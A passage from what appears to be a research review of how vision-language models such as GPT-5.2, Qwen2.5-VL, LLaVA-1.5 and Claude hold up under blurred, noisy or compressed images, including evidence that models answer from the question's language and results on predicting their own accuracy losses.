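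Two papers also give direct evidence that models guess from language. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) blurred selected parts of scientific figures. GPT-5.2's score fell from 91.6 to 88.9 when the model could infer the blurred details from the rest of the figure, and to 81.7 when it couldn't. In an example from *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model misread the numbers in a picture as it was increasingly blurred, but kept giving the correct difference between them. A correct answer about a blurred image therefore doesn't prove that the model could read it.

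Guessing from the question alone can't explain the object-recognition results. When Chandhok and colleagues gave a language model the same questions without the images, it was 8.7% accurate, barely above the 6.6% expected by chance. Such guessing may partly explain the low losses on MMMU and MMMU-Pro, since Saxena and colleagues' models got two thirds of their MMMU-Pro score without any image.

Input resolution may help explain why noise hurts some models more than others, though these studies hardly tested it. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes images 336 pixels wide, so shrinking a larger photograph to fit removes much of its pixel noise. Qwen2.5-VL can process larger images, so more of the noise may reach it. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, severe noise lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by only 7 points but Qwen2.5-VL's by 23, although their scores on clean images were only 5.5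 points apart. But the models differ in many other ways, and Parikh and colleagues didn't vary the resolution.

Shrinking an image also reduces blur, so resolution could affect how much blur harms a model. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* tested whether blur harms fixed-resolution encoders more. On 100 images, a fixed-resolution model with half a billion parameters lost 3 points and Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 4. The result doesn't support the idea, but the test was too small to rule it out.

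### Closed models

A limited search of preprints found no accuracy figures by corruption type for the closed models released in late 2026. The closest test is *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), which applied blur, noise, JPEG compression and occlusion at five levels and asked models to predict how much accuracy they would lose. It compared each model's predictions with a reference, the average loss of other open models. GPT-6.1 Terra's predictions missed its actual losses by only 2 points more than the reference did, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 3 points more, compared with 15 points for open models. These gaps don't measure robustness, because a model can accurately predict a large loss.

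Blur appears to be a continuing weakness in slightly older closed models. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on operating household devices from images. Its success rate fell from 55.0% to 38.5% under strong Gaussian blur, but only to 51.1% under heavy JPEG compression. The task depends on reading small labels and icons, so it is closer to TextVQA than to naming objects.

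*Losing the Plot* (2025) found the same contrast in chart reading with different models. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 45% under severe motion blur and 51% under severe defocus blur. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the most accurate model on clean charts at 88%, held up well under JPEG compression. The models usually answered even when the damage made a chart almost unreadable to people, and GPT-4o often remained confident when it was wrong.
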